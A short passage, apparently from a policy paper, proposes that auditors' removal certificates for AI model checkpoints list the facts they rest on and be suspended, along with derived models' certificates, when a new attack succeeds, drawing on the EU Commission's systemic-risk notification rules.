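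The Commission's guidelines contain a good precedent for this. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds the legal threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if any of the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

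A removal certificate could list the facts it depends on, such as the attacks that the auditor tried, the absence of filters during testing and the identity of the original model. The auditor would suspend the certificate while investigating a credible report that one of these facts was wrong. If the report describes a new attack and that attack works, the auditor withdraws the finding about the checkpoint and suspends every certificate it extended to a derivative based on that finding. The lineage records show which derivatives those are. A derivative that passed its own full audit also needs a test against the new attack, but its result may differ from its parent's.
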